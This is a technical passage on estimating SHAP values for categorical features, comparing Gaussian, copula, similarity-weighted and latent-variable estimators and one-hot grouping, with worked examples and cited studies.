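| Known features | True $v(S)$ | Gaussian $v(S)$ |
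|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $X_1$ only, or $X_2$ only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any coalition with $X_3$ | 1 | 1 |

The true Shapley values are 1/12 for $X_1$, 1/12 for $X_2$ and 1/3 for $X_3$. $X_1$ adds something only when it joins $X_2$ alone, where it adds 1/2 with weight 1/6, and likewise for $X_2$. The Gaussian values are 0, 0 and 1/2, because the Gaussian formulas get one of the eight coalition values wrong. One-hot encoding can't help, because the features are already dummies.

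Because every covariance is zero here, the Gaussian method also fails to account for dependence. It returns the marginal Shapley value, which it was meant to replace. The same happens in the region example with codes 1, 2 and 3.

Dependence in real data is seldom this well hidden. A more ordinary case is a feature that marks individuals with two characteristics at once, such as young drivers with sports cars. If we keep the two coin flips but set $X_3$ to 1 only when both are 1, the covariances capture part of the relationship. The best linear predictor of $X_3$ is then 0.75 when both are 1, 0.25 when only one is, and −0.25 when neither is. The true values are 1, 0 and 0, so the predictor is off by 0.25 in every group. For an individual with all three features equal to 1, the true Shapley values are 0.167, 0.167 and 0.417, while the Gaussian method gives 0.125, 0.125 and 0.5.

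Mixed features cause a related problem because the probability of a category given a continuous feature can't be a straight line over an unlimited range. For example, we can take two standard Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$ and replace one with a dummy that is 1 when that variable is positive. Redelmeier and colleagues created the categorical features in their simulations this way, but with more categories. The table compares the true probability that the dummy is 1 with the best linear predictor at two values $x$ of the continuous variable.

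| Correlation | $x$ | True probability | Best linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

A line fits the curve well when dependence is weak, but under strong dependence the curve is close to a step. This agrees with the simulations of Redelmeier and colleagues on mixed data, in which the Gaussian method's error rose sharply at correlations of 0.8 and 0.9.

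### The wrong spread and off-support samples

Suppose a feature has three equally likely categories, with dummies $D_1$ and $D_2$ for two of them. If $D_1=1$, then $D_2$ must be 0. Each dummy has mean 1/3 and variance 2/9, and their covariance is −1/9. The Gaussian formulas give $D_2$ a conditional mean of

$$\tfrac13+\frac{-1/9}{2/9}\left(1-\tfrac13\right)=0,$$

which is correct, and a conditional variance of

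$$\tfrac29-\frac{(1/9)^2}{2/9}=\tfrac16,$$

which is not. The true variance is zero. The Gaussian standard deviation is 0.41, so about 11% of the samples have $D_2$ above 0.5, next to a $D_1$ of 1.

The figure of 1/6 is a weighted average of two conditional variances. When $D_1=0$, which happens two-thirds of the time, $D_2$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its variance is 1/4. When $D_1=1$, its variance is 0. The average is $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac16$. A Gaussian has the same conditional variance for both values of $D_1$, so it understates the spread when $D_1=0$ and overstates it when $D_1=1$.

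These are off-support samples, artificial rows that cannot occur. They don't affect the average for a linear model, because the errors above and below the mean cancel. They can affect it for a tree, which sends each row down a single branch. Suppose a model predicts 200 for category 1, 100 for category 2 and 80 for category 3. As a linear function of the dummies, this is $80+120D_1+20D_2$, and its average given $D_1=1$ is 200, the correct value. A tree that splits first on whether $D_2$ exceeds 0.5, and then on $D_1$, predicts 100 for 11% of the samples, so the estimate falls to 189. A tree that splits on $D_1$ first gives 200. The two trees therefore get different estimates of $v(S)$ even though their predictions are identical for every possible individual.

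Keeping all the dummies of a feature together doesn't prevent this. When the whole feature is unknown and independent of the known features, the estimator draws $D_1$ and $D_2$ jointly from the Gaussian, and both exceed 0.5 in about 6% of samples. Integer codes can't produce two categories at once, but they distort the frequencies. If the codes are 1, 2 and 3 and a tree splits at 1.5 and 2.5, 46% of the samples fall in the middle category and 27% in each of the others, instead of a third in each.

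The Gaussian formulas do worst on rare categories. The next table shows how often a Gaussian sample is above 0.5 for an unknown dummy that is independent of all the known features.

| True share of the category | Share of Gaussian samples above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 28% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 1% | less than 0.0001% |

Gaussian samples almost never include a category with a share of 1%, so the estimates can give credit to a feature that has nothing to do with the prediction. Suppose a tree predicts 1,000 dollars for individuals in such a category and 0 for everyone else, so the average prediction is 10. For someone outside the category, the category's dummy should get −10, and a second, independent feature that the model doesn't use should get 0. When only the second feature is known, the true expected prediction is still 10, but the Gaussian samples give an estimate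 of 0. If the baseline is taken from the data, as shapr's developers recommend, each feature gets −5.

SAS and R's *Example 9.33* (2012) shows the same distortion outside SHAP. The simulation generated 5,000 values of a binary variable that is 1 with probability 0.25, deleted about half of them at random, and filled the gaps with Gaussian draws. The mean of the completed column was 0.249. Rounding the draws at 0.5, as a tree split does in effect, raised the mean to 0.265. This is a single dataset, but the shift matches the table's prediction of a three-percentage-point excess in the filled-in half of the rows.

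Reducing the random noise in the estimates doesn't remove this error. Goldwasser and Hooker applied Gaussian sampling to dummy variables in datasets on bank marketing, credit and income. They used a simpler model with known Shapley values to correct random fluctuations, which cut the variance of the estimates by roughly 80% to 95% on the German credit data with logistic regression. They state that the estimates are unbiased for the average under the approximate distribution, not the true one.

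### Rounding the samples

An obvious remedy is to convert every Gaussian sample to a valid category before running the model. Statisticians have tried this for decades in multiple imputation, which fills the gaps in a dataset several times with plausible random values. Like the SHAP estimators, multiple imputation draws unknown columns given known ones, and much of its software also assumes a multivariate Gaussian.

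*Multiple Imputation for Continuous and Categorical Data* (Kropko, Goodrich and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual rules for turning a continuous draw into a binary value. The simplest rounds the draw at 0.5. Another, from the R package Amelia, changes draws below 0 to 0 and draws above 1 to 1, then uses the result as the probability that the variable is 1. *Reference‐Based Multiple Imputation for Longitudinal Binary Data* explains a third rule, which moves the cut-off according to how common the category is overall. An earlier comparison of the three rules found this one the best.

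None of these fixes repairs the example with three categories. Given $D_1=1$, the share of samples with $D_2=1$ should be zero. Rounding at 0.5 gives 11%. The coin flip gives 16%, because half of the draws are positive and each of those has some chance of becoming a 1. The adjusted cut-off, about 0.54, still gives 9%, because it restores the category's overall frequency but not its frequency given $D_1$.

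Rounding can also introduce error where there was none. For a linear model, only the conditional mean matters, and rounding shifts the mean that unrounded draws preserve. The tutorial *Multiple Imputation for Longitudinal Data* likewise advises using unrounded values where the analysis allows it, and adds that none of the rounding rules is optimal.

The results of Kropko and colleagues suggest giving up the Gaussian instead. They compared imputation from a multivariate Gaussian with conditional imputation, which fits each variable with a model suited to its type, such as logistic regression for a binary variable. Conditional imputation was more accurate whenever the data included categorical variables. This was true even when they drew the data from a multivariate Gaussian and then cut some variables into categories, which is about as favourable to the Gaussian method as categorical data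 can be. The evidence is indirect because they measured the accuracy of imputed values and regression results, not of Shapley values.

### When the error is small or zero

Apart from sampling noise and errors in estimating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, the Gaussian estimate of $v(S)$ is exact if the model is linear in the unknown columns when the known features are fixed, and the conditional means of those columns are linear in the known ones. Linear models of independent features meet both conditions, however the categories are coded. So does a linear model with only two features, both one-hot encoded categoricals, if the dummies of each feature always enter a coalition together, because every coalition that needs estimating then contains a single feature.

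Explaining a logistic regression's log-odds instead of its probabilities removes the error caused by the wrong spread, because the model is linear in its log-odds but not in its probabilities.

Outside these cases, the error tends to be small when the dependence is weak, the categories are common and the model is close to linear. Errors in different coalitions can also cancel. The insurance example, which has 100 drivers, two types of car and three regions, shows how reliable these tendencies are. The table gives Shapley values for two sports-car drivers, one in the city with a predicted price of $200 and one in the countryside with a predicted price of $120. All the models predict the same price for each of the six combinations of car and region. The regression includes products of the car and region dummies. One tree uses dummies and splits on the city before the suburb, and the other uses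 alphabetical codes for the regions.

| Method | $v(\{\text{car}\})$ | City driver: car, region | Countryside driver: car, region |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 170 | 60, 40 | 53, −33 |
| Gaussian, regression on dummies | 170 | 60, 40 | 53, −33 |
| Gaussian, tree on dummies | 168 | 59, 41 | 51, −31 |
| Gaussian, tree on integer codes | 154 | 59, 41 | 42, −22 |

The regression is exact because the price is linear in the region dummies once the type of car is fixed, and linear in the car-type dummies once the region is fixed. The tree on dummies is off by a dollar or two.

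With integer codes, the city driver's attributions look just as good only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. The estimates of $v(\{\text{car}\})$ and $v(\{\text{region}\})$ are too low by 16 and 14 dollars, and with two features each Shapley value is off by only half the difference between these errors. For the countryside driver, the estimate of $v(\{\text{region}\})$ is 5 dollars too high instead, so the errors add up and each attribution is wrong by about 11 dollars.

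## What happens when each one-hot column gets its own Shapley value

One-hot encoding causes a problem even when every $v(S)$ is exact, whereas the errors in the Gaussian formulas come from wrong estimates of $v(S)$. If a model takes dummies as inputs, SHAP software by default gives each dummy its own Shapley value. Users who want a single number for a feature such as region or occupation often add up the values of its dummies. This sum generally differs from the Shapley value of the original feature, and splitting the feature also changes the values of the other features.

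### Splitting a feature adds coalitions

In the region example, where $f=10B$ and $B$ indicates region b, the region and $B$ each get a Shapley value of 3.33 for an individual in region b. Replacing the region with the dummies $D_b$ and $D_c$ increases the number of players from two to three.

Either $D_b=1$ or $B=1$ is enough to fix the prediction at 10. But $D_c=0$ only rules out region c, leaving a and b equally likely, so $v(\{D_c\})=5$. The original game has no coalition like this, because there the region is either fully known or not known at all. The dummies get

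$$\phi_{D_c}=\tfrac13\left(5-\tfrac{10}{3}\right)=0.556,$$
$$\phi_{D_b}=\tfrac13\left(10-\tfrac{10}{3}\right)+\tfrac16(10-5)=3.056.$$

$B$ carries the same information as $D_b$, so its Shapley value is also 3.056. The values of the two dummies add up to 3.61 instead of 3.33, and the value of $B$ is lower by the same amount. The three values still sum to 6.67.

The result also depends on which category the encoding omits. Every $v(S)$ behind this table is exact.

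| Columns for the region | Total for the region | Value of $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| One column, or one group of dummies | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| $D_b$ and $D_c$ | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| $D_a$ and $D_c$ | 2.78 | 3.89 |
| $D_a$, $D_b$ and $D_c$ | 4.17 | 2.50 |

With only $D_a$ and $D_c$, it takes both dummies to establish that the region is b. $B$ gets more of the credit because it arrives before the second dummy in two-thirds of the orders. With all three dummies, the region is more likely to be established before $B$ arrives.

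In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel show that summing is wrong in general, and give a formula to replace it. For a group $C$ of the $p$ columns, they define

$$\phi_C=\frac{1}{p-|C|+1}\sum_{S\subseteq\bar C}\binom{p-|C|}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(v(S\cup C)-v(S)\bigr).$$

This is the ordinary Shapley formula for a game in which the whole group is one player and each of the other $p-|C|$ columns is another. It gives the correct value, 3.33, for the region's dummies. Knowing all the dummies of a feature is the same as knowing its category, so every coalition in the grouped game has the same value as its counterpart in the original game, and the other features also get their original values. If there are several categorical features, each needs its own group, since any feature split into separate columns can distort the values of the rest.

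Amoukou and colleagues ran two experiments to measure the difference between summing the dummies' Shapley values and treating the dummies as one group. The first was a simulation with three continuous features and one categorical feature, in which the model used a different linear formula for each of the three categories. The summed values often had the wrong sign, and omitting one category gave much larger errors than keeping all three dummies. The second used census data and a random forest with four categorical inputs: marital status, type of employer, race and education. Across 5,000 people, switching from sums to groups changed the ranking of the features in 10% of cases. Education no longer looked important after the switch. They caution that the size of the difference depends on the data.

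### The cost of extra columns

Every added column doubles the number of coalitions. Seldon's *Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP*, a documentation page for the Python library alibi, uses a version of the census data in which 12 features become 49 columns. That raises the number of coalitions from 4,096 to about 560 trillion.

KernelSHAP avoids most of this work by sampling coalitions, but the sample covers a much smaller share of them when each column is a player. By default, alibi uses $2M+2{,}048$ samples for $M$ players, which is 2,072 for the 12 features (about half the possible coalitions) and 2,146 for the 49 columns. Treating each feature as one player therefore saves little time, but Seldon notes that it can reduce the variance of the estimates.

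The extra computing time is harder to avoid for methods that have to model a separate conditional distribution for each coalition. In simulations with only categorical features, Redelmeier and colleagues dropped the methods that require one-hot encoding once there were more than four features. Even the fastest of those methods took two to five times as long as their own method, which needs no encoding.

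### Rows with two categories or none

Marginal sampling causes a further problem when the dummies are separate players, because it can combine dummies from two people in a single row. Suppose the individual lives in region b, the encoding keeps all three dummies, and only $D_b=1$ is known. Two-thirds of the background rows come from region a or c, and each of these produces a row with two regions. If only $D_a=0$ is known, every background row from region a has its single 1 replaced by 0, which produces a row with no region.

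Omitting one category from the encoding hides the second error but doesn't remove it. If region a is omitted, changing $D_c$ to 0 in a background row from region c turns it into a row from region a.

The training data contain no rows with two categories at once, so they don't constrain the model's predictions for such rows. Conditional Shapley values don't depend on these predictions, because the rows have zero probability, but marginal Shapley values do. The earlier feature has three equally likely categories, for which a model predicts 200, 100 and 80. The next table gives Shapley values for the prediction of 200 from three models that agree on every possible individual.

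| Model | Prediction if $D_1=D_2=1$ | Value of $D_1$ | Value of $D_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 220 | 80.0 | −6.7 |
| Tree that splits on $D_1$ first | 200 | 76.7 | −3.3 |
| Tree that splits on $D_2$ first | 100 | 60.0 | 13.3 |

The value of $D_2$ changes sign, although the models differ only for a row that cannot exist. The total is the same in each case because the model has just one feature.

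With more features, summed marginal values are still correct if the model is linear. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that each column's marginal value then depends only on that column, so the values add up to the whole group's value. When the categorical feature interacts with other features, as it often does in a tree-based model, the sum can be wrong.

### Treating the feature as one player

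One way to make a categorical feature a single player is to keep the dummies but group them so that they enter and leave coalitions together. *groupShapley* (2021) recommends this for one-hot features, and shapr implements it. In alibi, users list the columns of each group when fitting `KernelShap`. Amoukou and colleagues described summing the dummies' Shapley values as the only option with TreeSHAP at the time, but *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) has since extended the marginal version of that algorithm to groups of columns.

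The other way is to put the encoder inside the explained model. The function passed to the explainer takes the original columns, encodes them and then calls the model, so the explainer never receives the dummy columns.

For KernelSHAP the two methods are equivalent. All the dummies of an unknown feature come from the same background row, so they always represent exactly one category. Seldon checked this with a logistic regression on the census data and 26 people. Both methods ranked the 12 features identically and gave very similar values.

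Grouping the dummies and putting the encoder inside the model are not equivalent for Gaussian estimators. With the encoder inside the model, the explainer receives the original categories, which a Gaussian estimator needs as numbers. If these numbers are integer codes, their arbitrary values again cause errors. Grouping the dummies is therefore the better choice for anyone who has to use a Gaussian estimator.

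Some users may want a value for each category as well as a correct total. The Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups, provides both. It averages only over orders in which the members of a group arrive consecutively. In the region example, $D_b$ gets 2.92 and $D_c$ gets 0.42, which add up to 3.33.

Summing is still common. An issue on alibi's GitHub, *KernelShap redundant/incorrect API for OHE of the categorical features*, calls it incorrect and proposes removing it, but Seldon's documentation still presents it alongside grouping. The R package shapviz also has a function for summing the values, *collapse_shap*. In Seldon's example, summing and grouping rank the features identically. This is weak evidence for summing, because the example explains the log-odds of a logistic regression, and the sums are correct for a linear model anyway.

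The same page also mishandles dummies when it computes "exact" Shapley values, because it multiplies each coefficient by the column's value without subtracting the column's average. The continuous columns average zero after standardisation, but the dummies don't. About 85% of the people in the training data are White, so most people receive the full coefficient of that dummy. Race ranks sixth in the "exact" results and last in KernelSHAP's. Seldon attributes the difference to the small background dataset, but the missing average would also make race look more important.

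### How sensitive SHAP is to feature representation

Grouping corrects for the way an encoding splits a feature. Other data preparation, such as binning ages or merging categories, changes the information in a feature. Two recent studies test how much these changes affect SHAP. How to interpret their results depends on whether the researchers retrained the model on the new representation or kept the old model and changed only its inputs.

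In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used, among other datasets, one covering 46,144 people in Virginia, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They one-hot encoded the categorical features, trained XGBoost models and added up the Shapley values of the race dummies to measure the importance of race.

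In the first set of experiments, they retrained the model each time. Sorting ages into bins moved age by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking, and when age had been the most important feature, it often dropped three to five places. The dataset has only eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts dummies separately. Merging racial categories also reduced the average importance of race. But a model trained on merged categories cannot distinguish the original ones, so the lower value may correctly describe a model that relies less on race.

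The second set of experiments simulated a company that wants to hide its model's use of age or race from an auditor. Hwang and colleagues state that they kept the model fixed, although in their formal description of the attack, the model is trained on the altered feature. They searched for the age bins that made age look least important. The SHAP values still added up to the originally predicted class for at least 88% of people. In a second dataset, on public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and the SHAP values added up to the originally predicted class for 98% of people.

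Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, examined what keeping the model fixed really means. Let $q$ be the function that replaces each age with the midpoint of its bin, $x$ the individual and $D$ the background data. Then

$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f\circ q,\;x,\;D)=\text{KernelSHAP}(f,\;q(x),\;q(D)).$$

This holds because $q$ changes one feature at a time, so binning before KernelSHAP combines two rows gives the same result as binning after. Explaining the old model with binned ages is therefore the same as explaining it for a different person against a different background. For example, with three bins of roughly equal numbers of people, every age from 44 to 90 becomes 67.

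To measure the effect, Patel trained a random forest on census data and placed the encoder inside the explained model, so KernelSHAP dealt with 12 features instead of 106 columns. Patel used 40 real rows as the background because a k-means summary would have averaged the category codes, and the encoder would have turned a fractional occupation code into a row with no occupation. Patel explained the predictions for 120 people with and without binned ages, and reran KernelSHAP on unchanged data to see how much the values vary by chance.

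| Age bins | Median change in age's value | Multiple of the change from rerunning | People whose predicted class changed | People with a large change in age's value but the same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5 of equal width | 0.0033 | 9 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10 of equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3 of equal size | 0.0062 | 17 | 1.7% | 90% |
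| 5 of equal size | 0.0036 | 10 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10 of equal size | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.8% | 45% |

The values are in units of probability, so the largest median change is only about two percentage points. "Large" means larger than 95% of the changes from rerunning KernelSHAP. The rankings barely changed. The median rank correlation between the original and binned explanations never fell below 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same.

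The shifts of up to 20 places in the 2025 experiments don't necessarily contradict this, because they were extreme cases from retrained models, in a ranking that apparently included many dummies. Retraining does seem to matter. When Patel trained a second forest on binned ages, age's share of the total attribution changed about twice as much as it did with the fixed model and five bins. That comparison changes both the model and its input, so it can't show how much of the extra change comes from the model alone.

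Patel found no comparison with random variation in the 2025 experiments, and such variation can be large. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran KernelSHAP for the same model and individual with different random backgrounds of 100 rows. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, two runs ranked different features first 43% of the time. On two smaller datasets, the same feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

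## Gaussian copulas, similarity weights and latent variables as partial repairs

Grouping a feature's dummies corrects the division of credit but doesn't reduce errors in $v(S)$. Several methods reduce those errors while keeping part of the Gaussian approach. Aas and colleagues proposed two of them, the Gaussian copula and similarity weighting. Similarity weighting uses real rows instead of artificial samples, but measures similarity with a covariance matrix. Latent-variable models treat a category as a range of values of a hidden Gaussian variable.

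### The Gaussian copula

A copula is a joint distribution in which every column, taken alone, is uniform between 0 and 1. Sklar's theorem says that any joint distribution function $F$ has the form

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_d)=C\bigl(F_1(x_1),\dots,F_d(x_d)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is a copula and $F_j(x_j)$ is the share of column $j$ at or below $x_j$. The $F_j$ describe the columns one by one, and $C$ describes how they depend on each other. Aas and colleagues take the $F_j$ from the training data and assume that $C$ is the copula of a multivariate Gaussian. For a given coalition, the method works as follows.

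1. Rank the values in each column, express the ranks as fractions, and convert each fraction to a normal score, the point with that fraction of a standard Gaussian below it.
2. Apply the Gaussian conditioning formulas to the scores and draw scores for the unknown features.
3. Convert each drawn score back to a fraction and take the value at that position in the sorted column.

A driver who is older than 84% of drivers has an age score of 1. If the scores for age and annual distance have correlation −0.5, this driver's distance score has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.87. If the draw is −1.2, the sampled distance is the 12th percentile of the distance column. Every sampled value comes from that column, so the negative distances that the plain Gaussian produced can't occur.

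For integer codes, the sampler therefore returns 1, 2 or 3 and not 2.3. shapiq departs from this slightly because it interpolates between neighbouring values in the sorted column, so it can return 1.4 if a draw lands between the last row coded 1 and the first row coded 2. With 300 rows and three equally common codes, this happens in fewer than 1% of samples. shapr's *R/RcppExports.R* also lists an interpolating quantile function next to its back-transformation.

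Each column's value is then almost always valid, but the combination of values in a row may not be. For example, if $D_1$ and $D_2$ are dummies for a feature with three equally likely categories, the copula method in shapr sets $D_2=1$ in about 5% of samples given $D_1=1$. The correct figure is zero, though rounding plain Gaussian samples does worse, at 11%.

### Ties and arbitrary order

A categorical column consists almost entirely of ties. According to shapr's source file *R/approach_copula.R*, the copula approach stops with an error if a column is stored as a factor, R's type for categorical data. If the user has already converted the categories to numbers, the code accepts them and gives tied rows their average rank, known as the mid-rank.

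In the region example, a, b and c are equally likely, $B$ is 1 only in region b, and the model is $10B$. With codes 1, 2 and 3, the regions have mid-ranks of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, which give scores of −0.97, 0 and 0.97. The scores for $B$ are −0.43 when it is 0 and 0.97 when it is 1. Regions a and c have opposite scores and the same value of $B$, so their contributions to the covariance cancel. Region b contributes nothing because its score is 0. The covariance is therefore zero again, and the copula method, like the plain Gaussian one, treats the region as irrelevant to $B$.

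The correct $v(\{\text{region}\})$ for someone in region b is 10, and the correct Shapley value of the region is 3.33. The table uses shapr's formulas, a large sample and a baseline from the data.

| Codes for a, b, c | $v(\{\text{region}\})$, plain Gaussian | $v(\{\text{region}\})$, copula | Shapley value of region, copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3.33 | 2.57 | −0.38 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 8.33 | 7.92 | 2.29 |

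The copula does worse than the plain Gaussian under both codings, and with codes 1, 2 and 3 it makes the region's Shapley value negative. Ties cause this. Normal scores of a continuous column have a variance close to 1, but mid-ranks give tied rows the same score, so the scores of $B$ have a variance of only 0.43. shapr samples with this smaller variance and then converts the draws back as if it were 1, so only 26% of the draws, instead of 33%, fall in the upper third of the column, where $B=1$.

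The loss is severe for rare categories. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for an unknown dummy independent of all the known features.

| True share of the category | Plain Gaussian samples above 0.5 | Copula samples equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 28% | 14% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1% | less than 0.0001% | less than 0.0001% |

Rescaling the scores to variance 1 would restore the correct shares in this table, but not the dependence in the region example, where the covariance is zero at any scale. It would not help with interactions either. A 0/1 column has only two scores, so ranking it only stretches and shifts it, leaving its correlations with other 0/1 columns unchanged. The copula therefore fails on the exclusive-or example, in which any two of three coin flips determine the third, just as the plain Gaussian does.

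shapiq has a different problem with ties. Its copula imputer inherits the Gaussian imputer's check for categorical columns, so integer codes with three or more categories get through here too. For the background data, the code uses mid-ranks. For the individual whose prediction needs explaining, it uses the share of rows at or below the individual's value. The two agree without ties. With three equally common codes, however, a background row with the highest code gets a score of 0.97, while an individual with the same code gets a fraction of 1, which the code trims to just below 1, and hence a score of 6.36. Suppose the score of an unknown continuous feature rises by 0.5, on average, for each unit of the region's score. The samples should centre on the 69th percentile of that feature, but they centre above the 99.9th.

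### Whether it matters that the copula is not unique

Sklar's theorem guarantees exactly one copula $C$ for continuous features, but many copulas can describe the same discrete data, because the data determine $C$ only at the cumulative fractions that occur in the columns. All copulas agree on the boundary, and *Bernoulli amputation* (2024) shows that data in 0/1 columns determine the copula at only one other point.

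Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors* (Geenens, 2019) argues that it causes serious inconsistencies and that researchers play them down. *A Review of Multivariate Distributions for Count Data* (2016) reports warnings against interpreting the dependence in such copulas, but also cites authors who see no major practical consequences.

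A copula's non-uniqueness does not by itself affect Shapley values. Two copulas that agree wherever the data determine them give the same probability to every combination of categories, and $v(S)$ depends only on these probabilities. Error comes from how the software selects a Gaussian copula. It computes the correlation from mid-ranks, and that correlation may not reproduce the observed frequencies.

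Geenens proposes a different construction for discrete data, based on ideas of the statistician Udny Yule, that separates each column's distribution from the dependence between columns. *The empirical discrete copula process* (2025) gives an estimator for these copulas and its large-sample theory when each column has finitely many values.

### Weighting real rows by similarity

Aas and colleagues designed their empirical method for data that are far from Gaussian in both their columns and their dependence. It draws no artificial values. For each coalition, it measures the distance between the individual $x$ and every training row $x^{(i)}$, using only the known features:

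$$D_i=\sqrt{\frac{(x_S-x^{(i)}_S)^\top\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-x^{(i)}_S)}{|S|}}.$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, scaled by the number of known features. It measures differences in standard deviations and discounts differences in features that duplicate one another. Each row gets the weight $w_i=\exp(-D_i^2/2\sigma^2)$, and the estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat v(S)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,f\bigl(x_S,x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

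To save time, the method can keep only the closest rows, such as those that together carry 90% of the weight. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how similar a row must be to get much weight. With a small $\sigma$, the estimate relies on a few close rows, so it has little bias but a lot of noise. As $\sigma$ grows, the weights even out and the method approaches KernelSHAP. Aas and colleagues either chose $\sigma$ using a version of AIC corrected for small samples or fixed it at 0.1.

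The Gaussian shape of the weights is not an assumption about the data. As in KernelSHAP, the unknown values in each completed row come from one real individual, so grouped dummies always represent exactly one category. But the method compares the known values using the Mahalanobis distance, which Olsen and colleagues say limits it to continuous features.

With integer codes, the distances between categories depend on the arbitrary order of the codes. In the region example, the squared distance is 1.5 between neighbouring codes and 6 between codes 1 and 3. The effect on the estimate depends on the bandwidth. At $\sigma=0.1$, neighbouring regions get a weight of about $e^{-75}$, so only exact matches count and the estimate of $v(\{\text{region}\})$ is 10, which is correct. At $\sigma=1$, the estimate is 5.1 with codes 1, 2 and 3, and 6.6 if regions b and c swap codes.

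With a small bandwidth, the method is therefore close to counting, as long as exact matches exist. When many features are known, there may be none. Nearly all the weight then goes to the row with the smallest distance, and which row that is depends partly on the codes.

One-hot encoding removes the order but makes distance depend on how common the categories are. If the feature's dummies are the only known columns, the squared distance between people in two categories with shares $p$ and $q$ is $1/p+1/q$, before dividing by $|S|$. With shares of 50% each, this is 4, equivalent to two standard deviations in a continuous feature. With shares of 1% and 50%, it is 102, or about ten standard deviations. Two people who differ only in a rare category therefore count as less alike than two people with very different ages. Redelmeier and colleagues had to use one-hot encoding to run the empirical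 method in their simulations.

Olsen and colleagues suggest Gower's distance as a replacement. For a continuous feature, it divides the difference between two values by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the categories match and 1 if they don't. The distance is the average across features. This makes all regions equally far apart, so in the region example both codings give the same estimate at any bandwidth. But a mismatch in region now counts as much as the age gap between the youngest and oldest driver, and two features that nearly duplicate each other count twice. Olsen and colleagues did not test the idea and kept the Mahalanobis distance in their comparison. The compiled routines listed in shapr's December 2025 documentation include the Mahalanobis distance but not Gower's.

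### Categories as ranges of a hidden variable

The copula method assigns a single score to each category, whereas a latent-variable model assigns it a range. If 20% of people report poor health, 50% fair and 30% good, the model assumes a hidden standard Gaussian variable with cut-offs at −0.84 and 0.52, and a person's health is fair if their hidden value lies between the two. The model also assumes that the hidden variables of different features are jointly Gaussian.

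To sample from this model, one first draws a hidden value for each known feature from the range its category allows. The Gaussian conditioning formulas then give hidden values for the unknown features, and the cut-offs turn these into categories. The hidden variables have variance 1, so rare categories occur as often as they should.

If two binary features each equal 1 half the time and agree in 80% of rows, the hidden variables need a correlation of 0.81. With this correlation, the model correctly gives the second feature an 80% chance of being 1 when the first is 1. shapr's copula method computes a correlation of 0.6 from the mid-ranks and gives 77%.

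Latent Gaussian models suit ordinal data because the order of the latent variable's ranges matches the order of the categories. The Python package *gcimpute* (Zhao and Udell, 2024) uses such a model to fill in missing values for continuous, binary, ordinal, count and truncated variables. Nominal variables are not among the listed types.

In *Probabilistic Missing Value Imputation for Mixed Categorical and Ordered Data*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, Zhao, Townsend and Udell extend the model to nominal features. A feature with $K$ categories gets $K$ hidden variables, and the largest one determines the category:

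$$x=\arg\max_k\,(z_k+\mu_k),\qquad z\sim N(0,I_K).$$

The shifts $\mu_k$ control how common each category is. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with $\mu_1$ fixed at 0, exactly one set of shifts reproduces any given set of positive category shares. Correlations between the hidden variables of different features describe how those features depend on each other. The categories have no order, so renaming or reordering them changes nothing.

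A Gaussian approach with latent variables can outperform variable-by-variable imputation, although the plain Gaussian did worse in the comparison by Kropko and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 100 repeated imputations and compared the imputed categories with the true values. The average cross-entropy loss (lower is better) was 0.278 for their method and 0.340 for MICE, a package that models each variable separately. This test is more relevant to SHAP than their comparisons of single best guesses, because $v(S)$ depends on the whole conditional distribution.

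Zhao and colleagues' sampling algorithm would fit SHAP well. It draws missing values given observed ones, so a coalition's known features could serve as the observed values, and a single fitted model would cover every coalition. But they developed and tested it for imputation, not for Shapley values, and the copula estimators in shapr and shapiq don't use it.

Even with the right kind of hidden variables, the dependence remains Gaussian. In the region example, the model can raise $v(\{\text{region}\})$ to at most 8.6, but the true value is 10. Region b occupies a wedge of the hidden space, where its variable exceeds both of the others, while the cut-off for $B$ divides the space along a straight line, so the wedge can't match either side of the line. The exclusive-or example still gives 1/2 instead of 1, because the best-fitting correlations are all zero.

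Computing time is another limit, because the time for each step of the fitting algorithm grows with the cube of the number of hidden variables. The eight categorical columns of the census data alone would need 102 hidden variables. Zhao and colleagues offer a low-rank version whose time grows linearly instead. They also suggest merging or dropping categories that make up less than about 0.01% of the rows, which may be too rare for estimating correlations.

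### A copula estimator with confidence intervals

None of these methods shows how uncertain its estimates are. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, a paper from September 2026, derives confidence intervals for a copula-based estimator. The intervals apply to the importance of a feature across the whole population, not to its Shapley value for one individual. The value of a coalition is

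$$V(S)=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-v(S))^2\bigr],$$

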